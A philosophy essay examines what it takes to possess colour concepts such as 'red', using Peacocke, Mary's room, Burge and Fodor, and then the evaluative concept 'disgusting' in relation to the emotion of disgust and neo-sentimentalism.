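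Marianna might be able to work out the colour of a splash. *Thought and experience*, a research project description from Umeå University, mentions two facts she could have learned. At dusk, red is harder to tell from black than from white, and in the dark a red light is as easy to detect as a white one. Looking at a splash, she could think that it would probably be hard to tell from black at dusk, and conclude that at least it isn't yellow. But this would be an inference from a theory, whereas the perceptual clause requires her to judge that the splash is red because it looks that way. After a few days of practice she would no longer need the theory and would satisfy the clause.

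While Mary is still in her room, we could say that she lacks the concept *red*, that she uses it deferentially, as Burge's patient used *arthritis*, or that she has another concept of the same property. Peacocke's test for telling concepts apart helps us choose. Nora, who has never heard of Mary's instrument, would learn something from the thought that what the instrument marks is red, but nothing from the thought that what is red is red. So *red* and *what the instrument marks* are different concepts. If red is a way of reflecting light, as physicalists about colour hold, they are concepts of the same property.

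Whether the thought is news to Mary depends on how she uses the word "red". If she has decided that it is simply short for "what my instrument marks", the thought is trivial to her, and her word does not express Nora's concept. If visitors then complained that the instrument had started to mark oranges, she would reply that those oranges are red in her sense. But a colour scientist would surely send the instrument for repair, because she intends "red" to mean what it means in her textbooks. It was therefore a discovery for her too that the instrument marks the right things. So Mary seems to have two concepts, *what the instrument marks*, which she fully possesses, and *red*, which she uses deferentially.

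The test is less helpful in deciding whether Mary acquires a new concept when she finally sees a tomato. Some philosophers conclude that she does, because she can attend to the tomato's colour and learn that *that* is red. But as the case of Burge's patient showed, the test works only for thinkers who fully grasp the concepts involved, and we are trying to find out whether Mary fully grasped *red* in the room.

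### What Mary can think before she sees a colour

Ball thinks Mary had the same concept all along. He argues that there are no *phenomenal concepts*, which are concepts a person can normally have only after a certain kind of experience. In her room, Mary can believe that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red, or that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. If phenomenal concepts existed, her beliefs would differ from those that sighted people express in the same words. Ball adapts Burge's arguments about arthritis to show that the beliefs are the same.

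According to one argument, Mary could truly say after her release that she used to wonder what it was like to see red, and now she knows. This seems to be true only if her old question and her new knowledge involve the same concept. By contrast, someone might once have known Venus only as the evening star and wondered whether it was bright. Even after learning about the morning star, she can't truly say that she used to wonder whether the *morning star* was bright.

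Ball also points out that Mary and Nora seem to share beliefs. A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that Nora has two concepts of red, one she shares with Mary and one she got from experience, but Nora isn't aware of having two sets of thoughts about red. And if Mary gained a new concept on leaving the room, she would also gain a new belief for nearly everything she already believed about red. For instance, she would learn that what it is like to see red is not a number, but it is hard to imagine this surprising her.

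These are good arguments against the claim that Mary lacks the concept *red* altogether. They do not show that she fully possesses it, because Burge's patient would pass the same tests, and nobody concludes that he understood arthritis as well as his doctor did. He shares many beliefs with the doctor, and he can truly say that he used to think arthritis could spread to the thigh and now knows that it can't.

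Michael Tye, who also rejects phenomenal concepts, accepts this distinction. Elpidorou quotes him in *Are Phenomenal Concepts Perspectival?* as saying that nobody can fully understand the word "red" without grasping what it is like to experience red, but that one can have the concept and think with it without full understanding. Tye relies partly on the fact that people misapply colour concepts. For example, some count certain shades of orange as red, but give in when everyone else corrects them.

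Elpidorou objects that such people have seen colours. Their mistakes show that someone can partly grasp *red*, but not that someone can do so without the experience. He imagines Abby, who has seen only blue, green and orange, and who takes a reddish colour for orange. She has applied the concept *orange*, which she got from seeing orange things, too widely, and her mistake does not show how she could get *red*. The objection seems right about Tye's argument. It is weaker against Ball, because most of his arguments concern Mary, who has seen no colours.

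Ball considers the proposal, which he credits to David Chalmers and an anonymous referee, that only *full* possession requires experience. He replies that if Mary's grasp were merely partial, someone should be able to complete it by telling her what she was missing, as the doctor did for the patient. Peacocke could naturally reply that the patient lacked information about joints, whereas Mary lacks a disposition to respond to how something looks. People don't usually acquire such dispositions by being told things, just as someone can read a great deal about a singer's voice and still not recognise it on the radio.

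Ball also imagines Lonely Mary, who has worked out the whole science of colour by herself and has no community to defer to. She could still introduce a concept by stipulating that "Q" refers to whatever it is like to be in a certain brain state, which happens to be the state people are in when they see red. Ball concludes that a person without colour experience need not rely on deference to have our concepts of it. But it is doubtful that Q is one of our concepts. When Lonely Mary leaves her room and sees a tomato, she can ask whether *this* is Q, and she will learn something from the answer. We could attribute the original Mary's surprise to her partial grasp of other people's concept, but Lonely Mary introduced Q herself, and nobody grasps it better. So the informativeness test seems to apply to her, and by that test Q is a different concept of the same thing.

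### Having seen colours and being able to judge by sight

Even philosophers who believe in phenomenal concepts often hesitate to say that a thinker must have had the experience to have the concept. Hume noticed that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably form an idea of the missing shade. Tye, in earlier work, allowed that surgery or a miracle could supply a phenomenal concept. Surgeons might put Mary's brain into exactly the state it would be in had she grown up among coloured things. She would wake up with apparent memories of ripe tomatoes and name colours correctly the first time she saw them. Philosophers also discuss Swampman, who has no past because he is a newly formed duplicate of a living person.

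The missing shade may not be a real exception. The Umeå University description suggests that only six colours are simple (red, blue, green, yellow, black and white) and that we perceive every other shade as a pure version or a mixture of these. Someone who had seen blue and white could then put together a missing light blue, much as anyone who has seen red, blue and stripes can think of red and blue stripes. They would still have to see a simple colour such as red to have the concept of it.

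The surgery and duplicate cases are harder to explain away. One could deny that these thinkers have the concept *red*, as the philosopher Donald Davidson denied that a copy of him could think about his friends, because it had never met them. But *red* seems different from the concept of a particular friend. If two people look alike, only the thinker's history determines which of them he is thinking about, whereas any ripe tomato will give the duplicate a sample of the right colour.

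Peacocke's perceptual clause covers both cases as it stands, because it concerns what a thinker is disposed to do when an experience presents something in a red′ region, regardless of the thinker's past. Mary satisfies it after the surgery, and so does the duplicate. A woman who went blind at forty also satisfies it, provided she would still recognise red things by sight if she could see again. Peacocke's later account also requires the thinker to have a sample of red, but a memory could serve as one, even a false memory implanted by a surgeon. So neither account strictly requires anyone to have seen anything, although people normally come to meet the condition by seeing colours.

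Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as learning. Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept such as *green*. He thought that people learn a concept by testing hypotheses about what it applies to, as in experiments where they look at coloured shapes and work out that "flurg" means green or triangular. They can't form that hypothesis unless they already have the concept *green*.

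Sundström (2018), in *Are Sensory Concepts Learned by "Abstraction" from Experience?*, agrees that nobody learns *green* in this way but holds that there is another way to learn it. If you have never seen a particular shade of blue and have no name or description for it, you can't yet think about that shade. Once you have seen it on a ball, you can think that ripe tomatoes are not that shade.

This new ability came with the experience rather than through reasoning, which is one reason to deny that you learned anything. But the change fits a general pattern in which people who experience a quality become able to think about it. We can imagine creatures who instead become able to think about blue by seeing white triangles, and about yellow by having an itchy nose. Because human beings aren't like that, Sundström thinks there is a good sense in which we learn such concepts from experience. He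 allows that we may also acquire them in other ways, such as by picking up the word "blue" from other people and deferring to them about what it means.

Sundström is concerned with the ability to think about a colour at all, which requires less than fully possessing the concept *red*. A toddler who sees one tomato does not learn from it where red stops and orange begins, or how to allow for green lighting when judging a colour. Mary knows all this before she leaves her room, so seeing red once may be nearly all she needs to possess the concept fully.

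The Umeå description also lists the shortcomings a person would have if she had done everything humanly possible to learn about red except see it. She would be worse at visualising red, slower to recall facts about it, and less reliable at finding and identifying red things. The project's working hypothesis is that we can describe all her shortcomings in this way without supposing she lacks any concept.

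The list seems accurate, but Peacocke would not accept the conclusion, because the perceptual clause requires a disposition to identify red things by sight. So the two sides could agree about everything Mary can and can't do and still disagree about whether this disposition belongs to the concept *red* or only usually accompanies it. Lonely Mary gives us some reason to think it belongs to the concept, since she knows all the science there is and still learns something from the thought that *this* is Q.

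### A philosopher who thinks that nothing is red

Ruth, the philosopher who rejects colour judgements, believes like Galileo that colours exist only in the perceiver. She fails the perceptual clause as Peacocke wrote it in 1992, but it is hard to believe that she lacks the concept. She and Nora disagree about whether tomatoes are red, and they couldn't disagree unless they were thinking about the same thing. Ball makes a similar point about philosophers who deny that there are experiences. We credit them with the concepts we apply to experiences, because they disagree with us.

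The British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that, whatever concepts a sentence uses, someone can understand it without accepting it. He applies this even to sentences such as "Every vixen is a female fox". In his example, Peter believes that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. Because Peter also believes that there are no vixens, he doubts even that every vixen is a vixen.

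Wikforss explains in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* that Williamson does not think Peter is secretly inclined to accept the sentence, or that he only partly understands it. The people in Williamson's examples can be experts, who understand their words as well as anyone does. Their competence depends on how they use a word overall, so one odd opinion does not undermine it if they are orthodox on many other points. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls the argument "devastating" against strict links between understanding and assent.

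Ruth fits this picture well. She agrees with Nora about which things look red and which shades look alike. She rejects hundreds of ordinary colour judgements every day, but always for the same reason. If she gave up her theory, she would at once agree with Nora about the colour of every object in the room.

Wikforss accepts that people can understand a word while rejecting any particular sentence that seems central to it, but she thinks Williamson goes too far in making understanding entirely independent of belief. Williamson suggests that people fail to understand a word when they have too little causal contact with the practice of using it. But two people can have the same concept without ever having been in contact. Wikforss thinks understanding depends on a person's beliefs taken together, not on any one of them. Ruth would count as understanding on this view too.

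Boghossian, who criticises dispositionalism about colour, sides with Peacocke here. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), he considers Vanna, an expert who has come to believe that the step from "A and B" to "A" fails in some remote field such as quantum mechanics. She may still find the step primitively compelling, since it strikes her as right when she considers it on its own, and she rejects it only because of her theory. So she still meets Peacocke's condition for conjunction.

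Williamson answers that in time Vanna may lose even the inclination to accept the step. She would then be like someone who has struggled free of a common fallacy, or of the prejudices of a bigoted community, and she could still explain to others where she thinks they go wrong. Boghossian replies that if she can't see why anybody would conclude that a woman who ate the apple and the pear ate the apple, it is not clear that she means by "and" what we mean. He adds that if our verdict doesn't depend on her sophistication, there should also be a child who first masters "and" without ever seeing any appeal in the step, which is hard to believe.

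Boghossian's defence covers Ruth if the tomato still strikes her as red and she overrules the impression, as we all do when a straight stick in water looks bent. The perceptual clause mentions a disposition to judge, but people can have a disposition without acting on it. Williamson himself gives the example of a handcuffed prisoner who is disposed to hit out.

Suppose, however, that after thirty years Ruth no longer feels any inclination to judge that tomatoes are red. She still seems to have the concept. Tomatoes look to her just as they always did, and she can still pick out by sight the things other people call red. She knows what a thing would have to be like to be red, and thinks that nothing is like that. Vanna has nothing comparable left once the step no longer appeals to her, so Williamson's argument is probably more convincing for *red* than for "and".

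We could amend the perceptual clause to require only that a thinker be disposed to judge colours by how things look when she has no general reason to refuse to do so. Ruth would meet this requirement, but Mary in her room still would not. A Stoic who denies that anything merits disgust may need a similar allowance.

Peacocke's later wording may seem to allow for this already, since it covers only thinkers who take their experience at face value, and Ruth doesn't. It would also handle an example from Wayne Davis that Verdejo (2018) uses against Peacocke in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*. Someone who has got used to wearing green sunglasses correctly judges that certain things are red although they look green. He has learned to discount how things look, as Nora does in the cellar, so he no longer takes his experience at face value.

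But the new wording could easily become empty. If anyone who failed to judge in line with an experience automatically counted as not taking it at face value, nobody could violate the requirement, not even someone who had no idea what "red" meant. Taking an experience at face value therefore has to be explained separately, perhaps as having no beliefs that give one reason to doubt it.

### Whether the dispositions presuppose the concept

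In *Having Concepts*, Fodor argues that all accounts on which having a concept is being disposed to sort things or draw inferences are circular. If dogs are the only things that bark, someone could sort dogs from everything else using only the concept *thing that barks*. Mary and Nora, who produce identical piles of tomatoes, illustrate the same point. We therefore have to specify what a person is sorting *by*.

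How someone would sort things in other possible situations doesn't settle which concept they have, because every possible triangle is a closed three-sided figure, yet *triangle* and *closed three-sided figure* are different concepts. Fodor concludes that only sorting things as dogs shows that someone has the concept *dog*, and that sorting them this way requires already having the concept.

Peacocke can answer this in the case of *red*. He says that Nora sorts by a kind of experience, which she could have without the concept, whereas Mary sorts by ticks on a slip of paper. Fodor might reply that the experience could equally lead Nora to apply some other concept, such as *looks red to me now*. But someone who had only that concept would not apply it to the tomato in the box. And if a supposed rival to *red* led people to make the same judgements in the kitchen, the cellar and the box, for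 the same reasons, Peacocke would say that it was *red*.

Peacocke has more difficulty explaining the concept "and". Like Ludwig, Fodor doubts that a thinker could find steps compelling because of their form without already having the concept. If the form is logical form, it includes conjunction. If it is only the arrangement of the words, it can't make the steps valid, because their validity depends on what "and" means. Peacocke's later account faces a similar worry, because the rule that the thinker tacitly knows itself contains "and".

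Peacocke could reply that people can follow a rule without having the concepts needed to state it, as they do with rules of grammar. That would break the circle, but it would make it less clear in what sense they know the rule. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) also finds his account circular. It questions whether he can separate the steps that belong to a concept from those that depend on factual beliefs.

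On Fodor's view, anyone who can think about red things as red has the concept *red*, so Mary and Ruth both have it. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, objects that this still identifies having a concept with having an ability, so it is a version of the kind of theory Fodor attacks. Fodor's view also does not explain what Nora understands about red that Mary does not.

### Full grasp, partial grasp and Verdejo's dilemma

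Verdejo presents a dilemma, first set out with Xavier de Donato in 2015, for anyone who defines concepts by their possession conditions. If people can possess concepts they only partly understand, the conditions for possessing a concept won't distinguish it from others. For example, if someone can possess *sofa* just by knowing that sofas are for sitting on and have an upholstered back and seat, the same condition fits *armchair*.

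If possessing a concept instead requires full understanding, the possession conditions may define concepts, but they exclude far too many people. Verdejo imagines Sally, who doesn't believe that sponges are animals but otherwise uses the word "animal" as biologists do. On this view, she would lack the concept *animal* and have a private one that leaves out sponges. Since almost everybody is wrong about something, people would share very few concepts.

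Peacocke had prepared a reply in *A Study of Concepts*. He distinguishes possession conditions from *attribution conditions*, which determine when we can truly say that someone believes something. A person who sees a certain dark shade of red in good light and does not judge that it is red fails the possession condition for *red*, but we can still truly report some of his beliefs using the word "red". Peacocke defended his general approach again in *Can possession conditions individuate concepts?* (1996).

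Verdejo thinks this reply misses the point of Burge's example. Burge was describing what the patient thinks, not just which words we may use to report it. If the patient isn't using the concept *arthritis* to think of his illness, it is hard to say how he is thinking of it. Verdejo also notes that in later books Peacocke seems to accept that people can possess concepts they only partly grasp.

One way out is to distinguish fully possessing a concept from being able to think with it. The condition for full possession can settle which concept *red* is, while a person who doesn't meet that condition can still think with the concept if something connects their thoughts to it. Mary's deference to other speakers provides this connection, since she intends to mean what they mean by "red" and is ready to accept correction. Verdejo doubts that there is a halfway state between possessing a concept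 and merely using a word, since neither Burge nor Peacocke explains what it would be. But deference does seem to explain it in Mary's case, as it did for Burge's patient.

Deference can't be the whole explanation, because some people who misunderstand a concept have nobody to defer to. The chemist John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory and was the leading expert of his time, believed that atoms are indivisible. We still say that he was wrong about atoms, not that he was right about something else. If even Dalton only partly grasped the concept of an atom, perhaps Lonely Mary only partly grasps Q, and her surprise at the tomato does not show that Q is a separate concept. The cases differ somewhat, though, because further research would have corrected Dalton, whereas Lonely Mary has already done all the research and is still surprised.

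The objection that full possession excludes too many people also matters less for *red* than for *animal*. Hardly anyone knows every kind of animal, but nearly everyone with normal colour vision can tell by looking that a ripe tomato is red. They may disagree about dark or orange shades, but the concept is vague there anyway.

What Verdejo calls the determination challenge remains. Part of it is to say how much error is compatible with having a concept. Mary is well within the limit. Someone who has overheard a foreign word for red, and does not know that it stands for a colour, is probably beyond it. There may be no exact point between these cases at which a person starts to have thoughts about red, and it isn't obvious that a theory of full possession has to supply one.

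## The concept disgusting and the emotion of disgust

*Disgusting* is probably the best candidate for an evaluative concept that works like *red*. Suppose Nora finds a carton of milk that has been at the back of her fridge for a month. She smells it, feels disgust and judges that the milk is disgusting. She bases this judgement on her disgust rather than on the date on the carton, just as she judges that a tomato is red from how it looks. But the comparison may fail, because people sometimes think that a thing doesn't deserve the disgust they feel at it, whereas nobody thinks that a tomato doesn't deserve to look red.

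### Causing disgust and meriting it

In the 1980s the philosophers John McDowell and David Wiggins compared values with colours. They wanted to say that things really have values, without making values wholly independent of human feeling. Colours seemed to offer a model, because a tomato really is red, yet it is hard to say what redness is without mentioning how red things look. McDowell suggested, according to Cuneo's (2001) summary in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate people.

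The word "merited" has no counterpart for colour. Red things normally cause a certain experience, and there is no further question about whether they merit it. But suppose Nora feels disgust at a birthmark on a stranger's face. She may be ashamed of the feeling, because she thinks there is nothing disgusting about a birthmark. She could still think this if everyone in town recoiled from it, so her judgement isn't just about how most people would react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) formulates the view as the claim that a thing has a value if and only if it merits the corresponding response.

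McDowell was answering J. L. Mackie, who thought that objective values would be too queer to exist. In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) argues that McDowell's answer, depending on how we read it, either vindicates realism about values without really answering Mackie or answers Mackie but puts that realism at risk. We can leave open this dispute about what values are and still ask what Nora must be disposed to do in order to think that something is disgusting.

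It matters more here whether things can merit disgust. Wiggins said that a value and the attitude towards it are "made for each other". The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that people merit respect, but that it is just a brute fact that certain things make us sick. Zagzebski (2003), who cites both of them in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, draws a similar contrast between the concepts *nauseating* and *rude*. Whatever makes you feel nauseated is nauseating to you, and you can't be wrong about it. But a remark can offend you without being rude, or be rude without offending you, and we don't say that it is rude "to you". She suspects that Martha Nussbaum, who has written about disgust and the law, would put *disgusting* much closer to *nauseating*.

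English seems to allow both uses. Someone who calls coriander disgusting will usually settle for saying that it is disgusting to them, but someone who calls a neighbour's treatment of his dog disgusting will not. We also apply the stricter standard to physical things, as the birthmark example shows, and *disgusting* is a value only by that standard.

McDowell himself had doubts about this example. In his lecture *Projection and Truth in Ethics* (1988), he calls it a confusion to think that some things are disgusting in themselves, independently of their relations to us, and that in feeling disgust we perceive this. He thinks the confusion arises because we project our feelings onto the world. This explanation works only if we can say what the feeling is without mentioning the property it supposedly creates. He finds it plausible that we can do this for disgust but perhaps not for amusement.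 An inclination to laugh is not enough for amusement, since people also laugh from embarrassment. Perhaps we can identify amusement only as finding something funny. Amusement and funniness would then be "siblings", meaning that neither would be the source of the other.

If McDowell is right, disgust is a poor model for the values he most wanted to defend. But it is a good model for Peacocke's approach. A possession condition can avoid circularity more easily if we can describe the feeling on its own, as Peacocke hoped to describe colour experience using red′.

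### Neo-sentimentalism and its two problems

Neo-sentimentalists use the idea of merit to explain what people think when they make evaluative judgements. On their view, for Nora to judge that the milk is disgusting is for her to judge that disgust is a fitting response to it. This is better than saying that whatever disgusts her is disgusting, because it allows that she could be wrong about the birthmark.

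In *Value and emotions*, Tappolet states that something is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to it, shameful if and only if shame is, and so on. She calls concepts such as *admirable*, *shameful* and *disgusting* "affective concepts". The words for them usually come from the words for emotions, although English has no such word for anger or guilt. Emotions and the matching values also have a similar structure. For example, both come in degrees, and both can be positive or negative.

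Tappolet defends the claim that *disgusting* is evaluative against two objections. The first is that "disgusting" may mean only that a thing can disgust people, just as "bendable" means only that a thing can be bent. Tappolet replies that to call one thing more disgusting than another is to rank it as worse in at least one respect, whereas being bendable implies nothing about being good or bad. The second objection is that people don't always use the word to criticise, since they may complain that a Halloween costume is not disgusting enough. But *good* is evaluative even though we sometimes say that a wine is too good to cook with.

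Neo-sentimentalists have more trouble explaining what "fitting" means. Suppose a demon will hurt you unless you feel disgust at a fresh peach. You would have a good reason to feel disgust, if you could, but the peach still wouldn't be disgusting. So a fitting emotion can't simply be one that we have good reason to feel. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* problem.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson proposed that an emotion is fitting when it presents its object accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with their example of envy, which presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may be fitting even if it is mean-spirited and makes you miserable. The demon's threat gives you a reason to admire the demon, but it doesn't make your admiration accurate.

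This solution leads to the other standard problem, circularity. Disgust presumably presents the milk as disgusting. If disgust is fitting when this is accurate, then neo-sentimentalists have told us only that the milk is disgusting if and only if it is disgusting. Tappolet accepts the circle because she isn't trying to break *disgusting* down into simpler concepts. She thinks the equivalence is still worth stating because it shows how we learn about values. She follows Wiggins, who suggested that we have nothing more fundamental than admiration to appeal to when we try to find out whether something is admirable.

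The circle would be a more serious problem if feeling disgust were simply judging that something is disgusting, as one prominent theory of emotion implies. Then nobody could feel disgust without already having the concept, so we couldn't use the feeling to explain what having the concept involves. Tappolet rejects that theory, arguing that one can be afraid of something without having the concept *fearsome*. She thinks emotions are like perceptions, which can represent a thing as having a property even to a creature that has no concept of that property.

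### Two concepts, and two ways to connect them

*Not quite neo-sentimentalism* (Oliver-Skuse 2017) applies Peacocke's account directly to values. It keeps the link between values and emotions but denies that *disgusting* and *fitting target of disgust* are the same concept. Peacocke's test for telling concepts apart supports this denial. Nora learns nothing from the thought that what is disgusting is disgusting, but she might well learn something from the thought that what is disgusting is a fitting target of disgust, which philosophers have had to argue for. The two concepts could still pick out the same property, as *water* and *H2O* do.

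If there are two concepts, then thinking that the milk is disgusting is not a way of thinking about disgust, and we have to explain how the concept *disgusting* is connected to the emotion. The emotion could be part of what follows from applying the concept (an *affective output condition*) or part of what leads a thinker to apply it (an *affective input condition*).

Under an output condition, anyone who judges that the milk is disgusting must find it compelling to feel disgust, or at least to think that disgust is merited. Requiring the feeling seems too much. A man who has cleaned drains for thirty years can tell a customer that her drain is disgusting while feeling no disgust. Requiring only the thought that disgust is merited is more reasonable, but is still too strict for children. A three-year-old who pushes away a plate and says that it is disgusting seems to understand the word,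 but probably has no idea that an emotion can be merited.

Some adults would fail the condition too. Suppose that Emily is a Stoic. The ancient Stoics held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, and that our ordinary emotions misrepresent other things as good or bad. Emily accordingly denies that anything merits disgust, but she can still think that a blocked drain is disgusting. A neo-sentimentalist could say that she contradicts herself, and perhaps she does, if to be disgusting just is to merit disgust. But someone who denies that water is H2O is also mistaken about what water is, and still has the concept *water*. Emily applies "disgusting" to the same things as everybody else, and her mistake, if she is making one, is about when emotions are appropriate.

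Oliver-Skuse prefers an input condition: to possess certain evaluative concepts, a thinker must be rationally compelled to form evaluative beliefs in response to certain emotions. Roughly, *disgusting* is the concept C that a thinker possesses only if, when she feels disgust at something, she finds it primitively compelling to judge that the thing is C. The three-year-old meets this condition without thinking about merit, or even about disgust. Emily meets it too, as long as her philosophy hasn't changed how the drain strikes her. If she became stricter and refused to call anything disgusting, she would resemble Ruth, who refuses to call tomatoes red. The condition would then need the same allowance for people who have a general reason not to judge.

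The concept's reference depends on its inputs and outputs together, as it did for "and". If we knew only that people go from feeling disgust at a thing to judging that it is C, then C could be *disgusting*. But it could also be *something I feel disgust at now*, or *disgusting or frightening*, since the step from disgust to that last judgement is just as safe. We can rule out the other two by looking at what people do with the judgement. Nora pours the milk away, and wouldn't serve it even to a guest with a blocked nose. She thinks it is still disgusting when the lid is on and she can't smell it. If she found out that the smell came from her shoes, she would take the judgement back. None of these outputs is a feeling or a thought about feelings, so the child and Emily can share them.

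Peacocke's rule for finding the reference must also allow for misplaced disgust. Nora's disgust at the birthmark inclines her to judge that it is disgusting, and the rule shouldn't pick a reference that makes this judgement true. For *red*, the rule applied only to judgements made when perception was going well. For *disgusting*, it would apply only to those made when disgust is fitting, which brings back the notion that caused trouble for neo-sentimentalists. The notion is less troublesome here because the philosopher uses it to say what the concept refers to, and Nora doesn't have to think about fittingness. Explaining what makes disgust fitting still requires a theory of value, which an account of concept possession doesn't provide.

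### Frank, who treats his disgust as evidence

The input condition requires more than a reliable link between the feeling and the judgement. Suppose that Frank judges the things that disgust him to be disgusting, but only because he believes that his feeling disgust at something is correlated with its being disgusting. When he smells the milk, he notes that he feels disgust, recalls that things that disgust him nearly always turn out to be disgusting, and concludes that the milk probably is too. If he stopped believing in the correlation, his feeling of disgust would give him no reason to call the milk disgusting.

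Frank's step is not primitively compelling, because he infers the conclusion using a further premise. He therefore fails the input condition, although he may call exactly the same things disgusting as Nora does. The man who calls things red only when his pocket colour meter beeps fails the perceptual clause for a similar reason. Unlike that man, Frank doesn't rely on an instrument, and unlike Mary in her colourless room, he has the relevant experience. He feels disgust at the right times but uses the feeling in the wrong way. So if the input condition is correct, even a person with a full set of reliable emotions may not fully possess the concepts that go with them.

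We could say that Frank lacks the concept *disgusting*, that he grasps it only partly, or that he has a different concept of the same property. He must have some way of thinking about disgustingness that doesn't depend on his own disgust, or he could never have noticed the correlation.

Which of the other two verdicts is right seems to depend on how he came by the word. If he picked it up from other people, intends to mean what they mean by it, and would accept their corrections, then he is like Burge's patient, and thinks that the milk is disgusting using a concept he only partly grasps. If he instead noticed for himself that certain things have a property that makes people wrinkle their noses and open windows, and made up a word for it, then he has a concept of his own, as Lonely Mary did. In that case he discovered that the things he feels disgust at usually have this property, whereas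 Nora would be puzzled if someone offered her the corresponding thought as news.

Frank differs from an ordinary careful person, even though we all treat some of our feelings as he treats his disgust. A woman who feels uneasy about a new colleague, and can't say why, might trust the feeling because her unease has been right before. But she knows what it would be for the colleague to be untrustworthy, and she can find out by other means, such as by seeing whether he keeps his promises. Frank can check his disgust only against what other people call disgusting, and they rely on their disgust directly. If everyone were like Frank, no one would have anything to check their disgust against. A computer program that predicts what people will call disgusting depends on them in the same way.

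### Whether people take their disgust at face value

The input condition assumes that people who feel disgust at something are ordinarily inclined to judge it disgusting. Many philosophers of emotion would agree. Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, holds that emotions are "affective perceptions", which can justify judgements without inference. Milona (2021) quotes her example of indignation at the harsh punishment of a toddler. In feeling it, she writes, "it seems to you that the punishment is in fact unjust". Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016) list other philosophers who think that when we respond emotionally to something, it thereby seems to us to have some value. On this view, we trust our emotions by default, as we trust our eyesight, and withhold judgement only when we have reason to doubt them.

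According to Monteleone's *Emotional Insight*, a review of Michael Brady's 2013 book of the same name, Brady denies that people normally treat the mere fact that they are afraid as a reason to believe they are in danger. They "feel the need for justification" and look for it in the thing they are afraid of. A man who is terrified of a lion notices its claws and teeth, and these are his reasons for thinking it dangerous. Once he has noticed them, his fear gives him no further reason. Fear helps by keeping his attention on the lion, but it is at best a temporary substitute for the real reasons.

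If the same is true of disgust, the input condition faces a problem. People would not find the step from disgust to *disgusting* primitively compelling, but would take its correctness to depend on something else.

However, Brady's observation may be compatible with the condition. People can look for reasons and still be inclined to judge before they find any. If Nora saw a blue tomato, it would strike her as blue before she looked again and checked the light. A step can also be primitively compelling for someone who goes on to look for reasons, as long as having the concept doesn't require looking for them. An adult may ask what exactly is wrong with the milk, but we don't conclude that the three-year-old who doesn't ask has failed to understand the word.

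It is also unclear whether the search for reasons comes from the emotion. Monteleone accepts that emotions hold our attention but doubts that they aim at understanding. He describes a dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks at him. The driver's anger lets him shift the blame instead of helping him understand that he nearly caused an accident. Angry people can also be ingenious at finding evidence that they have been wronged. Perhaps those who honestly look for reasons do so because they care about the truth, or about being fair. If so, careful people search for reasons, but having the concept doesn't require it.

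Besides, Nora's disgust at the milk does not seem redundant in the way that fear of the lion does. Sharp teeth and claws make a lion dangerous whatever anybody feels about it. Nora can say that the milk is sour, lumpy and full of bacteria, but so is some yoghurt, and she likes yoghurt. It is hard to see how any list of properties could establish that the milk is disgusting without relying on how people feel when they smell it.

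Brady could answer that our disgust does depend on what we believe about a thing. If someone told Nora that the smell came from an expensive cheese, her disgust might fade, and she would change her mind. This is true, but she seems to change her mind because her feeling has changed. If she felt as much disgust as before, she might conclude that some expensive cheese is disgusting.

Brady's objection gives us a reason to qualify the input condition. Nora thinks her disgust at birthmarks is a prejudice, and it would be odd to count this against her grasp of *disgusting*. The condition should therefore cover only thinkers who have no particular reason to distrust the feeling, just as the perceptual clause for *red* covers only those who trust the light and their eyes. The qualification will matter more often for disgust, because most of us have far more reason to distrust our disgust than our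 eyesight.

### Judging without feeling disgust

Nora can judge that the milk is disgusting when she has a cold, or when her brother describes it to her over the phone. The input condition doesn't cover these cases, so the account needs a second condition, just as the account of *red* needed the general clause in addition to the perceptual one.

Zagzebski explains how such judgements arise. She distinguishes seeing someone *as* pitiful, which requires feeling pity, from seeing *that* someone is pitiful, which doesn't. Similarly, at night you can tell from the shape of a stop sign that it is red, without having any sensation of red. In her view, we first apply a concept such as *pitiful* to a person in front of us while feeling pity. Later we learn to apply it without the feeling, to people we have only heard about, who lived long ago, or who exist only in novels. She calls this process "thinning".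 We need it because much of our talk is about things that are not in front of us, but a judgement made without the feeling motivates us less to act. She thinks that concepts such as *right* and *ought* result from a further stage of thinning.

According to Zagzebski, a person who makes such a judgement without the feeling must at least have had it before, and must probably keep a faint copy of it in memory. The input condition is less strict, because it concerns what a thinker is disposed to do, not what has happened to them. The man who cleans drains probably satisfies both requirements. He remembers what disgust was like, and if something disgusted him again, he would call it disgusting. A newly formed duplicate of him would never have felt disgust, but could still satisfy the input condition.

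Zagzebski also disagrees with Oliver-Skuse's approach on a more basic point. She holds that to feel pity for someone is already to see them as falling under the concept *pitiful*. If disgust worked in this way, people would need the concept *disgusting* to have the feeling that leads them to apply it, and the input condition would be circular. Disgust seems less likely than pity to work in this way. A baby who can't yet talk may seem to feel disgust at spoiled food, and it is hard to believe that the baby has the concept. If Tappolet is right that emotions can represent things without concepts, the condition is not circular.

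Someone who has never felt disgust could probably acquire the concept *merits disgust* from other people. For example, the clerk in the food laboratory, who thought of disgustingness as "whatever code 7 on the form stands for", might hear from friends that disgust is an unpleasant feeling that makes people push things away. The clerk already knows, from admiration and anger, what it is for a feeling to be merited. The clerk could then think that spoiled milk merits disgust, and with practice might become an excellent judge of what merits it.

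The clerk would still not fully possess the concept *disgusting*, because the clerk has never had a feeling that made it compelling to call something disgusting. This is awkward for neo-sentimentalists who think there is only one concept, because they have to say either that the clerk can't really think that the milk merits disgust, or that the clerk understands "disgusting" as well as anybody.

Mark Johnston takes a harder line, holding that someone who has never been moved by the particular ways in which things are beautiful, banal or horrific is ignorant of those values. He doesn't require strong feeling every time, since a cool appraisal may sometimes be appropriate. We can perhaps accept this and still say that the clerk has the concept *merits disgust*. Someone can think about a value, and even detect it reliably, while being ignorant of it in the way Mary is ignorant of red.

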